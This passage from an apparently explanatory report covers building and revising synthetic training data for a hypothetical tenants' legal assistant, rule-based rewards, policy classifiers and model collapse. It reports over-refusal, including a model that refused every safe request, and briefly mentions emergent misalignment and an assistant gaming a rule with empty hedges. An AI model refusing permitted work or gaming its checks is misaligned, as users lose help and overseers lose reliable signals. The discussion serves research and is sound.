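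The tests should also cover behaviour close to the suspected error. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), student models whose teacher had a favourite colour also became more likely to name similar colours. An assistant that has learned to give opinions on friends' cases might also give them on relatives' or neighbours' cases.

Finally, the team can plant an error in the training data and measure how much of it the student learns. It could take 500 correctly labelled pairs about pets and reverse 20% of the labels for one student, 40% for a second and 60% for a third, with a fourth trained on the correct labels as a control. The synthetic pairs cost about $102 per 10,000, so most of the expense is in training and in reading the answers. With 200 test questions about pets per student, the difference between error rates of 30% and 10% would have a margin of error of about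 8 points. If the student's error rate stays low when 20% or 40% of the labels are reversed but jumps at 60%, the training is suppressing minority errors and amplifying majority ones.

The team plants a second error to test the filter. They tell the generator to prefer telephone advice to visits in person, delete every answer that mentions either, and train a student on the rest. If that student recommends the telephone more often than a control trained on equally filtered data from an unmodified generator, the filter has let the preference through. The team should delete these students and their data afterwards, so that nobody uses them to train the real assistant by mistake.

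## Changing the specification and rebuilding the data

Once the tenants' assistant passes its tests under version 1, the team turns to version 2, which requires opinions on individual cases and keeps referrals for deadlines and evictions. Version 2 might take an afternoon to write, but the team built almost everything else in the project around version 1, including the tests the assistant has just passed.

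### What a revision invalidates

| Part of the project | Effect of version 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Most still work, but the team needs more about deadlines and evictions. |
| Demonstrations | A referral now shows the wrong behaviour unless a deadline or an eviction is at stake. |
| Preference labels | Many now favour the worse answer, and some pairs contain no acceptable answer. |
| Annotators' training | The annotators have learned to reward referrals. |
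| Judge's instructions | They tell the judge to fail any opinion on an individual case. |
| Gold set | Many of the 250 pairs where a referral was right need a new label. |
| Evaluations | A test that counts opinions as mistakes would now fail a correct assistant. |

The team has to relabel the gold set first, because a new judge checked against the old labels will pass if it still applies version 1 of the specification and fail if it applies version 2 correctly.

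Human annotators also need new training. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes how projects refine their guidelines in a pilot and anyone who joins later practises on documents that already have gold labels. After a revision, experienced annotators have to repeat much of this process, and the practice documents need new labels.

In practice, old labels often stay in the data. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper on content moderation by online platforms, that relabelling existing data after a change to the guidelines is often impractical. A dataset can then contain labels from several versions of a policy, and nobody can tell them apart unless someone recorded the version.

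### Relabelling, regenerating and adding corrections

Relabelling keeps both answers and changes only which one counts as better. This works if one of them meets the new specification, which may be uncommon in the tenants' dataset. The team produced many of the rejected answers by prompting the generator without the specification, and those answers tend to tell the tenant flatly that she should get her money back. If the team swapped the labels, the assistant would learn to give opinions, but with too much confidence.

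Regenerating a pair keeps the tenant's message and replaces the answers. For synthetic data, this costs only slightly more than relabelling, because judging accounts for nearly all of the cost. At Banerjee and colleagues' rates, relabelling 3,000 pairs with a judge would cost about $30, and regenerating them would cost about $31.

A pipeline that takes the specification as an input is easy to rerun. Lowet and Kurzeja changed only the reference document, the description of the behaviour and a few details to switch their pipeline from Claude's constitution to the control handbook. The pipeline shows the model only the relevant section of the document when it writes or rewrites a response. If a team records the section used for each response, it can find the examples to replace when that section changes.

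The tenants' team could regenerate all 10,000 pairs for $102, only $71 more than regenerating the 3,000 that need it. But it would throw away 7,000 pairs it had already checked, and might alter behaviour that version 2 does not change.

Deleting the outdated pairs is better than keeping them and adding corrective examples. Suppose 3,000 outdated pairs favour a referral. If the team adds 3,000 similar pairs that favour an opinion, the labels on these questions cancel out. For 90% of them to favour the new behaviour, the team would need 27,000 new pairs, which would cost about $275 from a model or $35,100 from crowdworkers at $1.30 each. The dataset would also consist mostly of one kind of question. If the outdated pairs have no tags, a judge with version 2 in its prompt can read all 10,000 pairs for about $100 and flag those that need a new label or contain no acceptable answer.

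Corrections can also affect behaviour they were not meant to change. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on behaviour that is right in one context can repeat it in another where it is wrong. In the paper's illustration, a model fine-tuned on data from a research setting gives misaligned answers in a privacy-sensitive one. If all the new examples show the tenants' assistant giving opinions on deposits, it may start giving them on evictions too. The corrections should therefore include eviction cases where a referral is still the right answer.

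### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI developed a method that needs much less new human data when a policy changes. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) point out that human safety labels are expensive and go out of date as guidelines change. Instructions can also leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own preferences. In one of the paper's experiments, some annotators favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which does not help people in other countries.

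The method starts from a written policy that sorts requests into categories and assigns each category a type of response. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for people who mention harming themselves, also acknowledges how the person feels. The model should answer everything else, including safe requests that look like harmful ones.

Mu and colleagues break this policy into 21 propositions, true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A grader, a language model prompted with instructions and a few examples, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The researchers ask narrow questions because they found that models answer them more accurately than broad ones, such as how well an answer follows a long policy.

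Rules then rank the possible combinations of propositions. For a harmful request, the best answer apologises, declines and doesn't lecture the user. A judgemental refusal ranks lower, and an answer with the forbidden content ranks lowest. To use these rankings in reinforcement learning, the researchers turn them into a number and add it to the score from an ordinary reward model, which has learned only general helpfulness from human labels:

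total reward = reward model's score + w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + …

Each φ is either the probability of one proposition or a combined probability, such as the probability that the answer is ideal. There are 18 to 23 of them for each type of response. Each w is a weight that the researchers fit to the rankings. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model writes four answers of different quality, for example a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one with the forbidden content. The fitting procedure then minimises the average of this loss over pairs of answers to the same prompt:

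loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. Setting the weights by hand generally led to more over-refusal.

Other developers use rules only to label the training data. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a classifier picks five rules from a pool of 100 for each pair of answers, favouring relevant rules on which the two differ most. A model scores both answers on those rules, and the scores determine the label. If a team using this method changed a rule, it would have to relabel the affected pairs and retrain the reward model.

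### What changes when one rule changes

In the tenants' example, suppose the ordinary reward model scores a confident opinion on the deposit at 2.0, a careful opinion at 1.5 and a referral at 1.0. The grader checks whether the answer gives an opinion on the tenant's case and whether it states how uncertain that opinion is. For simplicity, assume the grader always gives a probability of 0 or 1 for each check.

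Under version 1, the referral must score at least 1 higher than both opinions. A weight of −2 on giving an opinion is enough, and stating uncertainty needs no weight. Under version 2, the careful opinion should rank first, the confident one second and the referral last. The weight on giving an opinion rises to 0, and the weight on stating uncertainty becomes 1.5.

| Answer | Reward model's score | Total under version 1 | Total under version 2 |
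|---|---|---|---|
| Confident opinion | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Careful opinion | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Referral | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The team has to rewrite the ranking rule, generate new answers for fitting and refit the weights. If version 1 had no proposition about uncertainty, the team also has to add one, with a grader prompt and some human labels to check that prompt. The ordinary reward model and the other grader prompts stay the same.

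The human labels for existing propositions also remain valid when the specification changes, because they record what an answer contains, such as a referral. Preferences between answers can become outdated because they depend on the specification. A team that expects frequent revisions should therefore have its lawyers record what each answer contains as well as which answer they prefer.

Version 2 still requires a referral when a deadline is running, so the team has to sort the prompts and use separate weights for those cases. The sorting can be wrong. When Mu and colleagues sorted their prompts automatically, the labels matched human labels for 85% to 96% of prompts, depending on the type of response. The mix of prompts may also need adjusting. Their model's soft refusals were poor in style until the researchers used about four times as many prompts that called for a soft refusal.

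New weights have no effect on an assistant that the team has already trained. It needs another round of reinforcement learning, followed by new tests.

### Comparing the rules with human labels

Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers themselves to tune the grader's prompts. For the human baseline, they had annotators rate four answers from 1 to 7 for each of about 6,700 prompts, or about 26,800 answers in total. The annotators also supplied an ideal answer for each prompt, and had been labelling similar prompts for several months. The baseline used about 52 times as many human-labelled answers. The difference in effort was smaller, because each of the 518 answers needed a label for every relevant proposition. If the relevant propositions were only the 13 to 18 used to fit the weights for each type of response, the total was about 7,600 yes-or-no labels.

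The researchers then compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. Evaluators on the team read answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one. The last column of the table comes from an automated test on 790 harmful prompts, scored by Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta.

| Training data | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests answered | Combined score (F1) | Harmful prompts handled safely |
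|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 85.7% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% | 98.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 95.2% |

The rule-based model has the best combined score because it rarely refuses safe requests. But the score weights safety and helpfulness equally, so even the model with no safety training beats the human-data model. On the harmful prompts, the rule-based model gave unsafe answers about four times as often as the human-data model (4.8% against 1.2%). A developer who considers an unsafe answer much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer the human data.

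The size of the grader matters a great deal. Mu and colleagues tested four sizes on their hand-labelled answers.

| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

The smallest grader did worse than chance. Even the largest was right only 82.9% of the time when judging whether an answer fully complied with the request, compared with 99.2% when judging whether it contained an insult. Judging whether an answer "gives an opinion on an individual case" is probably closer to judging compliance, the harder of the two. Models trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests.

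The first version of the human dataset produced a model that refused every safe request in the evaluation. The researchers had asked annotators for varied answers, but had not said how many safe prompts should have a bad refusal among their four answers. Only a third of the safe prompts had one, so the data contained three times as many refusals marked as good as refusals marked as bad. The safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training set, but that was enough for the reward model to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers fixed this by replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The human-data results in the table come from the corrected dataset.

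This history makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the human-data model's remaining over-refusal may come from the mix of examples rather than from poor judgement by the annotators. The result still favours the rules, which penalise any needless refusal the model produces in training, even if no one thought to include such a case in a dataset.

Mu and colleagues also tested a smaller model trained with safety data from an outdated policy. It often refused safe requests. Adding the rule-based reward cut its over-refusal by about 10 percentage points and made it safer, even though the reward model was still trained on the old labels. With the up-to-date human reward model, the reduction was about 16 points. Rules can override some of what a reward model has learned from old labels, which is useful when the labels are too expensive to replace.

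According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since it launched GPT-4.

### Giving a model the rules at run time

A team can also leave the training data unchanged and give a model the current rules with each request. The team can put version 2 in the assistant's system prompt, though long documents from users may weaken its effect. It can also have a second model check every answer against the specification before the tenant sees it.

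In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check text against a written policy. A traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and never sees the policy behind them, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the new models take a policy and a text, reason about how the policy applies to the text, and return a verdict along with the reasoning. Developers can therefore change the policy by editing its wording, without retraining the model.

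OpenAI already used a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner. The company often starts a new product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. The drawback is that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some launches. To limit this, OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide which content needs the slower check.

Accuracy is also limited. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for a test in which the model applies several policies to each text and gets credit only if every verdict is correct.

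| Model | Texts with every verdict correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

These numbers understate accuracy on individual policies, because a text counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. If each text came with five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. Still, OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks.

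Palla and colleagues suggest that labelled data can be more reliable than a prompt partly because individual misunderstandings of the policy tend to average out in a large dataset, whereas a prompt has to convey every nuance by itself. They also cite research showing that small changes, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can noticeably change a model's answers. The tenants' team should therefore repeat its checks even after an edit that changes only the layout.

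For the tenants' assistant, a check with Qwen-3-32B would cost about $0.0003 per answer, the same price as a single vote from Banerjee and colleagues' judge. At that price, 100,000 checks would cost as much as regenerating 3,000 pairs. The larger problem is that a check can only stop a bad answer. That might be enough if version 2 banned something new, but version 2 calls for opinions that the assistant has learned not to give, and blocking its referrals won't make it good at writing those opinions.

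Anthropic trains the classifiers that screen Claude's inputs and outputs on examples, most of them generated from a constitution that lists allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Claude writes prompts and answers for each category, then varies them by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known attacks. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can revise the constitution and generate new data. A fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor helps prevent over-refusal, and Anthropic can presumably reuse it as long as those queries remain allowed.

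Some revisions are too extensive to handle rule by rule. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 explains the reasons behind its principles instead of listing standalone rules, as earlier versions did. After a rewrite on that scale, a developer would probably have to regenerate most of the data.

### What the tenants' revision costs

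Published measurements of the time or money that a revision takes are hard to find. OpenAI reports only that updating Safety Reasoner's policies takes less time than retraining a classifier. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) similarly describes rewriting human annotators' guidelines for a model as quicker and cheaper than fine-tuning. The rewriting raised the model's F1 score, which reflects both missed items and false alarms, from 0.36 to 0.58, a large improvement that still leaves many errors.

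The earlier prices give an estimate of what the tenants' revision would cost. Suppose version 2 invalidates 3,000 of the 10,000 pairs, and the team's tags show which ones. Crowdworkers at $1.30 per pair would charge $3,900 to relabel them. Regenerating them would cost about $31, plus $650 for one new human label on each of the 500 gold-set pairs. The synthetic route would then be roughly six times cheaper, or about 130 times cheaper without the gold-set labels.

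Both routes also require retraining and evaluation. Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 GPU-hours on experiments that included more than 200 training runs, so a run averaged less than 50 GPU-hours. At an illustrative $1 per GPU-hour, three runs of that size would cost the tenants' team at most $150. For the evaluation, two people read the new assistant's answers to 300 prompts. The last column assumes that lawyers are paid $6 to $15 per judgement and that two of them label the gold set, as in the original checks.

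| Item | Crowdworkers | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling 3,000 pairs (human route only) | $3,900 | $18,000 to $45,000 |
| Regenerating 3,000 pairs (synthetic route only) | $31 | $31 |
| Relabelling the gold set (synthetic route only) | $650 | $6,000 to $15,000 |
| Three training runs | $150 | $150 |
| Evaluation by two readers | $780 | $3,600 to $9,000 |
| Total, human route | $4,830 | $21,750 to $54,150 |
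| Total, synthetic route | $1,611 | About $9,800 to $24,200 |

Regenerating the pairs accounts for about 2% of the synthetic total with crowdworkers and at most 0.3% with lawyers, so the revision would cost almost the same if the pairs were free. The tenants' retraining is cheap because the team trains only a small set of add-on weights, but full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on a larger model could easily become the largest cost. The table leaves out engineering time and the cost of retraining annotators.

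Human checking also determines how long the revision takes. At six minutes per pair, each lawyer needs 50 hours for the gold set and 30 for the evaluation, which takes eight weeks if they can spare ten hours a week. With human annotation, ten lawyers could relabel the 3,000 pairs in three weeks and two of them could finish the evaluation in another three, for six weeks in total. Model-generated data may therefore be slower, though it is cheaper.

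The team can save the most by relabelling only the gold-set pairs that the revision affects. If those are the 250 where a referral used to be right, the cost falls to $3,000 to $7,500, and the work takes two and a half weeks instead of five. Dropping the human check altogether would be risky. In *SpecAlign* (2026), which generates preference data from specifications, two doctoral students and a separate model still checked the labels of the final dataset.

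### Problems with cheap revisions

An assistant may keep some of its old behaviour after the team retrains it. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 in ways that made them harmful, then tried to reverse the effect with further training. This worked partly or fully in most cases, and best in the largest model. But when the harmful training had used code, the smallest model was more harmful after the corrective training than before it. Harmful training is a more drastic change than a rule about referrals, so this result only suggests a possible risk for changes of that kind.

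The model that the new training starts from also matters, because preference training penalises movement away from it. Suppose the version 1 assistant refers 99% of individual cases, and the new labels favour an opinion 90% of the time. By the earlier formula for the effect of a biased judge, with β at 0.5, the best possible model gives an opinion in about 45% of cases if training starts from the version 1 assistant, and about 99% if it starts from a base model that gives opinions half the time. With β at 0.1, both would be close to 100%. Since a training run costs the tenants' team less than $50, the team should normally start again from the base model.

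Teams can also become careless about revisions when they are cheap. If new data costs $31 and the checks cost thousands of dollars, a team will be tempted to change a rule every week but check the results only twice a year. Run-time rules make this even easier, because an edit takes effect immediately. Palla and colleagues warn that prompt changes are difficult to track, which makes it hard to establish later why a system made a particular decision.

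Some qualities are hard to turn into rules. In its account of rule-based rewards, OpenAI uses the example of a high-quality essay and suggests rules for clear requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human feedback for qualities like coherence. Even the tenants' rule on uncertainty is hard to check with a yes-or-no question. An assistant could satisfy it by adding "I may be wrong" to every answer, which would tell the tenant nothing about her own case. The lawyers' preferences are a better guide to whether an answer is tactful and suitably cautious.

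Finally, people sometimes notice that a rule is unclear, while a model judge will usually apply one interpretation. For example, version 2 requires a referral when a deadline is at stake, but it is unclear whether a deadline four years away counts. A lawyer would probably ask about this, whereas a judge may count such deadlines in every pair, and its consistent votes can make the ambiguity easy to miss.

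For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled a random sample of posts from the social network Bluesky and disagreed on 31. They settled 21 by discussion, and a third annotator decided the other ten. The discussions led the researchers to refine the guidelines before applying them to the rest of the data. But people don't always notice problems either. The annotators in OpenAI's experiment worked from instructions with a serious gap, which the researchers found only after the trained model had refused everything. Before generating any new data, the tenants' team can have its two lawyers label about 50 borderline pairs under version 2 and discuss their disagreements.

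### Versions and regression tests

After that discussion, the team finalizes the wording of version 2. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier trained on synthetic data, with a constitution that is also final before generation begins and covers both what to block and what to allow. The team then gives the text a version number and a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character changes. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) uses hashes this way for a system that classifies Portuguese legal communications, with fixed rules that derive every label from the specification.

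For every training example, the team should record the specification's version, the rule the example tests, the generator, the judge and the judge's prompt. It can then find the 3,000 outdated pairs without running a judge on all 10,000. It should also keep the old dataset and the old assistant in case version 2 turns out badly.

Version 2 makes two changes, allowing opinions on individual cases and requiring statements of uncertainty. If the new assistant starts hedging on simple questions, the team won't know which change is responsible. It's worth testing them separately, since training a trial version with only one change would cost less than $100 for data and computing. The pattern of mistakes can also suggest what to change next. In *MAC* (2026), a model maintains a list of rules for finding private information in text. It adds a rule when the system misses too much, removes one when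 there are too many false alarms, and edits rules that are too broad or too narrow.

A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The team gives the same prompts to the old and new assistants and compares the answers. The prompts must be different from those in the training data, which is harder to ensure when a generator keeps producing new examples. To avoid overlap, *Narrow Decision Models* divides its themes, templates and phrases into training and test sets that share no items or paraphrases before generating any data.

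| Test prompts | Correct answer under version 2 | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | A direct answer without needless hedging | Clearly more referrals or hedging than under version 1 |
| Individual cases without a deadline or eviction | An opinion that states its uncertainty | Fewer correct answers than the target set in advance |
| Individual cases with a deadline or eviction | A referral | Any opinion where the old assistant gave a referral |
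| Tasks unrelated to renting | The same quality as before | A clear drop in quality |

For the general questions, the team should compare the two assistants on the prompts that only one of them got right. If there are 12 such prompts and the new assistant got 10 of them wrong, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. The deadline and eviction cases need a stricter standard and many prompts. Even if the new assistant passes 100 out of 100, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

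Once the team has checked a judge against the new gold set, the judge can run these tests cheaply after every change. The lawyers then read the answers that changed and a random sample of the rest. When they find a mistake, the team adds similar prompts to the regression set and records the correct answer under the current version, so that at the next revision the team can see which of these answers also have to change.

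## Training repeatedly on model output

Even one round of training on model output can pass the generator's errors to the student, and each further round gives small errors another chance to grow. Rare kinds of question can also disappear from the data. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety model collapse. By the time the tenants' team writes version 3 of the specification, it will have an assistant that can answer many tenancy questions. Having that assistant write or judge the new training data would be convenient, but the team would run the risk of collapse if it then had the version 3 assistant do the same for version 4.

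### How sampling alone reduces variety

The simplest case of model collapse uses a normal distribution in place of a language model. We draw n samples from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The fitted mean is the sample average, m, and the fitted variance is the samples' average squared distance from m. We then draw n samples from the fitted distribution and repeat the process.

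The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean:

sum of (x − μ)² = sum of (x − m)² + n × (m − μ)²

The left side has an expected value of nσ². The last term has an expected value of σ², because the average of n samples has a variance of σ²/n. That leaves (n − 1)σ² for the sum of squared distances from m, and dividing by n gives the expected variance:

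after one round: (1 − 1/n) × σ²

after k rounds: (1 − 1/n)^k × σ²

With 100 samples per round, the expected variance falls by 1% each time, to about 37% of the original after 100 rounds. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, but the variance still eventually shrinks to zero if the sample size stays fixed, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. This happens because the random errors multiply. For example, if one round halves the variance and the next raises it by half, the variance ends up at 75% of its starting value.

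The process is slow when samples are large. With 10,000 samples per round, the expected variance falls by only about 1% over 100 rounds, so sampling error poses little threat to the tenants' most common questions. Rare questions are more vulnerable. If 3 of the 10,000 prompts are about tenants who rent a houseboat mooring, and each new generator reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, the next dataset has about a 5% chance of containing no such prompts. The chance that they have disappeared rises to about 39% after five rounds and 60% after ten. Once they are gone, no later generator can learn about them from the data.

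### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse with a paper in Nature in July 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then prompted the model with each block of 64 tokens in the collection to predict the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on this dataset and continued this way for nine generations. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

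The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on the original articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. With no original data in later rounds, it rose by 20 to 28 points, so the models kept part of what they had learned but predicted the articles much less well. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance degraded only slightly.

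The text also changed. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with more architecture, though it got dates wrong. The ninth-generation model continued the same passage with black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. Later models mostly produced text that was highly probable under the first model, but they also produced some that the first model would almost never produce. They had lost rare content and introduced new errors.

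The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The model was tiny by current standards, and nobody removed bad output between rounds. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which favours highly probable sequences and so tends to discard unusual wording even in a single round.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

In the harsher version of that experiment, each round's data replaced all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers more often add new data to what they already have. The researchers trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next model trained from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far.

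Replacing the data raised the error on unseen stories with each round, whereas accumulating it kept the error the same or lowered it. This wasn't only because the accumulated datasets were larger. When the researchers replaced the old stories with an equally large set of new synthetic ones, the models still got worse, though more slowly. (Even the "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment compares the first generation of data with later ones, and doesn't involve human writing.)

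For linear regression, they derive exact results by extending earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. The true relationship is linear with d inputs, and the inputs are independent and normally distributed. Each round reuses the same T inputs, with T at least d + 2. The latest model generates new labels for them, with random noise of variance σ². After n rounds, the expected error is:

replacing: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

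accumulating: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Labels from round i make up a fraction 1/i of the accumulated data when they arrive, so their noise shifts the model 1/i as much, and the squared error from that noise shrinks to 1/i². The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's error. The middle column uses the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which replaces the sum above when the data is all synthetic but grows each round.

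| Rounds | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Accumulation therefore limits the damage, but in this model it never improves performance. Every round adds some error, though less each time. The results were also weaker for image models than for language models. The image models' error still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

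Some researchers doubt that keeping the original data is enough to prevent collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The two sides partly mean different things by collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether a model's error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data still reduces it, and a model's error can stop falling but remain bounded.

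*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a third arrangement, in which each round combines the original real data with output from only the latest model. This can avoid collapse if the synthetic share is small. If the tenants' team accumulated everything, it would include the outdated referrals from version 1, so it should accumulate only the prompts, answers and labels that are still valid.

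### Adding outside information

In the examples so far, the original data is the only source of information about the world. In practice, developers usually also have a person, a judge, or a program that tests the answers to accept or reject generated examples. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) calls this a verifier and studies how good it has to be.

Researchers trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, a task whose answers a computer can check. When the model generated 50 answers to each problem, at least one was within 1% of the correct value for 60.4% of the problems. But the answer it assigned the highest probability was that close for only 19.2%. The model could often produce a good answer without ranking it first, so a verifier can help by picking out the good answers.

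For a simplified problem with two classes and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues derive the point at which verification fails. Suppose the generator is wrong with probability p, and the verifier keeps a fraction φ of correct examples and a fraction ψ of wrong ones. Correct examples outnumber wrong ones in the final dataset if (1 − p) × φ > p × ψ, or:

p < φ / (φ + ψ)

The trained model becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below this threshold, and learns the opposite of the truth if it is above. A judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones can therefore be used with a generator that is wrong up to 75% of the time, as long as the errors are spread evenly. But if the judge misapplies the rule on friends' cases, it might keep 10% of the good answers on that subject and 90% of the bad ones, which would lower the threshold there to 10%.

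Experiments with real models were less clear-cut, but the verifier still made a large difference. A new eigenvalue model trained on 10 million unverified generated examples, 50 times as many as in the generator's original training set, did worse than the generator. A perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy.

Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on one-eighth of a news-summary dataset, then had it summarise all the articles. They selected the one-eighth of its summaries most similar to the human-written ones, and a model trained on that selection did better than one trained on the full human dataset. However, the selection relied on human summaries of every article, which a team trying to save on human work would not have.

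When the researchers used a fine-tuned Llama 3 as the verifier instead of the human summaries, the results were about the same as with random selection, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the generator. Letting Llama 2 select from its own summaries worked better. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 picked examples that were easy to learn, and that the larger pool of articles also provided new information. The model that writes the best summaries may therefore not be the best judge of them, which is another reason to test judges on a gold set.

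### Where repeated filtering leads

Feng and colleagues trained on filtered data for only one round. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens over many. In their linear regression setting, the verifier has its own, possibly wrong, belief about the correct answer, and rejects data too far from it. Each round moves the model closer to this belief:

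expected distance from the verifier's belief after k rounds ≈ ρ^k × starting distance, with ρ between 0 and 1

This leaves out a noise term that disappears if the amount of verified data keeps growing. If the verifier is unbiased, the model approaches the truth. If it has a small bias, the model usually improves at first, as filtering removes random errors, then levels off or gets worse. A large bias makes the model worse. The model reaches the same end point faster with a stricter verifier.

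As a rough analogy, suppose the tenants' judge accepts answers as if 60% of friends' questions should get an opinion, when under version 1 none should. The first assistant gives opinions on 10% of them. If each round closes 30% of the remaining gap to 60%, the fifth assistant gives opinions on about 48%. The assistant moves closer to the judge's mistake each round, even though the mistake itself stays the same.

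Yi and colleagues tested the theory on two generative models. One learned to draw handwritten digits from only 500 real images, then trained for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. The verifier was trained on up to 60,000 real images. With the strongest verifier, the model scored 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a model trained directly on all 60,000 images. With weaker verifiers, image quality plateaued early or declined. Even the strongest verifier tended to reject digits that were harder to generate, which reduced variety.

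The second experiment used news summaries and a language model with 135 million parameters. When the researchers kept only the summaries closest to the human-written ones, quality rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, quality fluctuated around its starting level for all 15 rounds, so unfiltered training doesn't always lead to a visible collapse.

The amount of data in each round matters too. *Spend Wisely* (2025) used a reward model to filter training data for mathematical reasoning. With the same amount of data each round, performance rose and then fell. Increasing the amount from round to round generally led to steadier gains, though some of those runs also declined after very long training. The plateau in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments came from using more synthetic data in a single round, so it doesn't show whether further rounds would help.

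Fresh human data is another source of outside information, and it doesn't have to consist of complete examples. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) keep human text and change only some of its tokens, and they prove that this keeps the error bounded in their theoretical setting. The tenants' team could similarly keep the messages that real tenants write, with permission and without names, and generate only the answers. This would also bring in new kinds of dispute that no generator had produced.

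### Repeated training on a behaviour

Most of these results concern models that learn to reproduce a whole distribution of text, images or numbers. The tenants' team wants something narrower, and its assistant can word most referrals in much the same way without harm, as long as it still recognises the unusual cases. The judge also compares every answer with a written specification, which changes only when the team edits it. Lambert argues that collapse mostly happens when a model trains on its own unfiltered, repetitive output, and that human data, varied teachers and good filters largely prevent it. His argument is plausible for quality and variety, but it doesn't rule out the slow drift towards a biased judge that Yi and colleagues describe.

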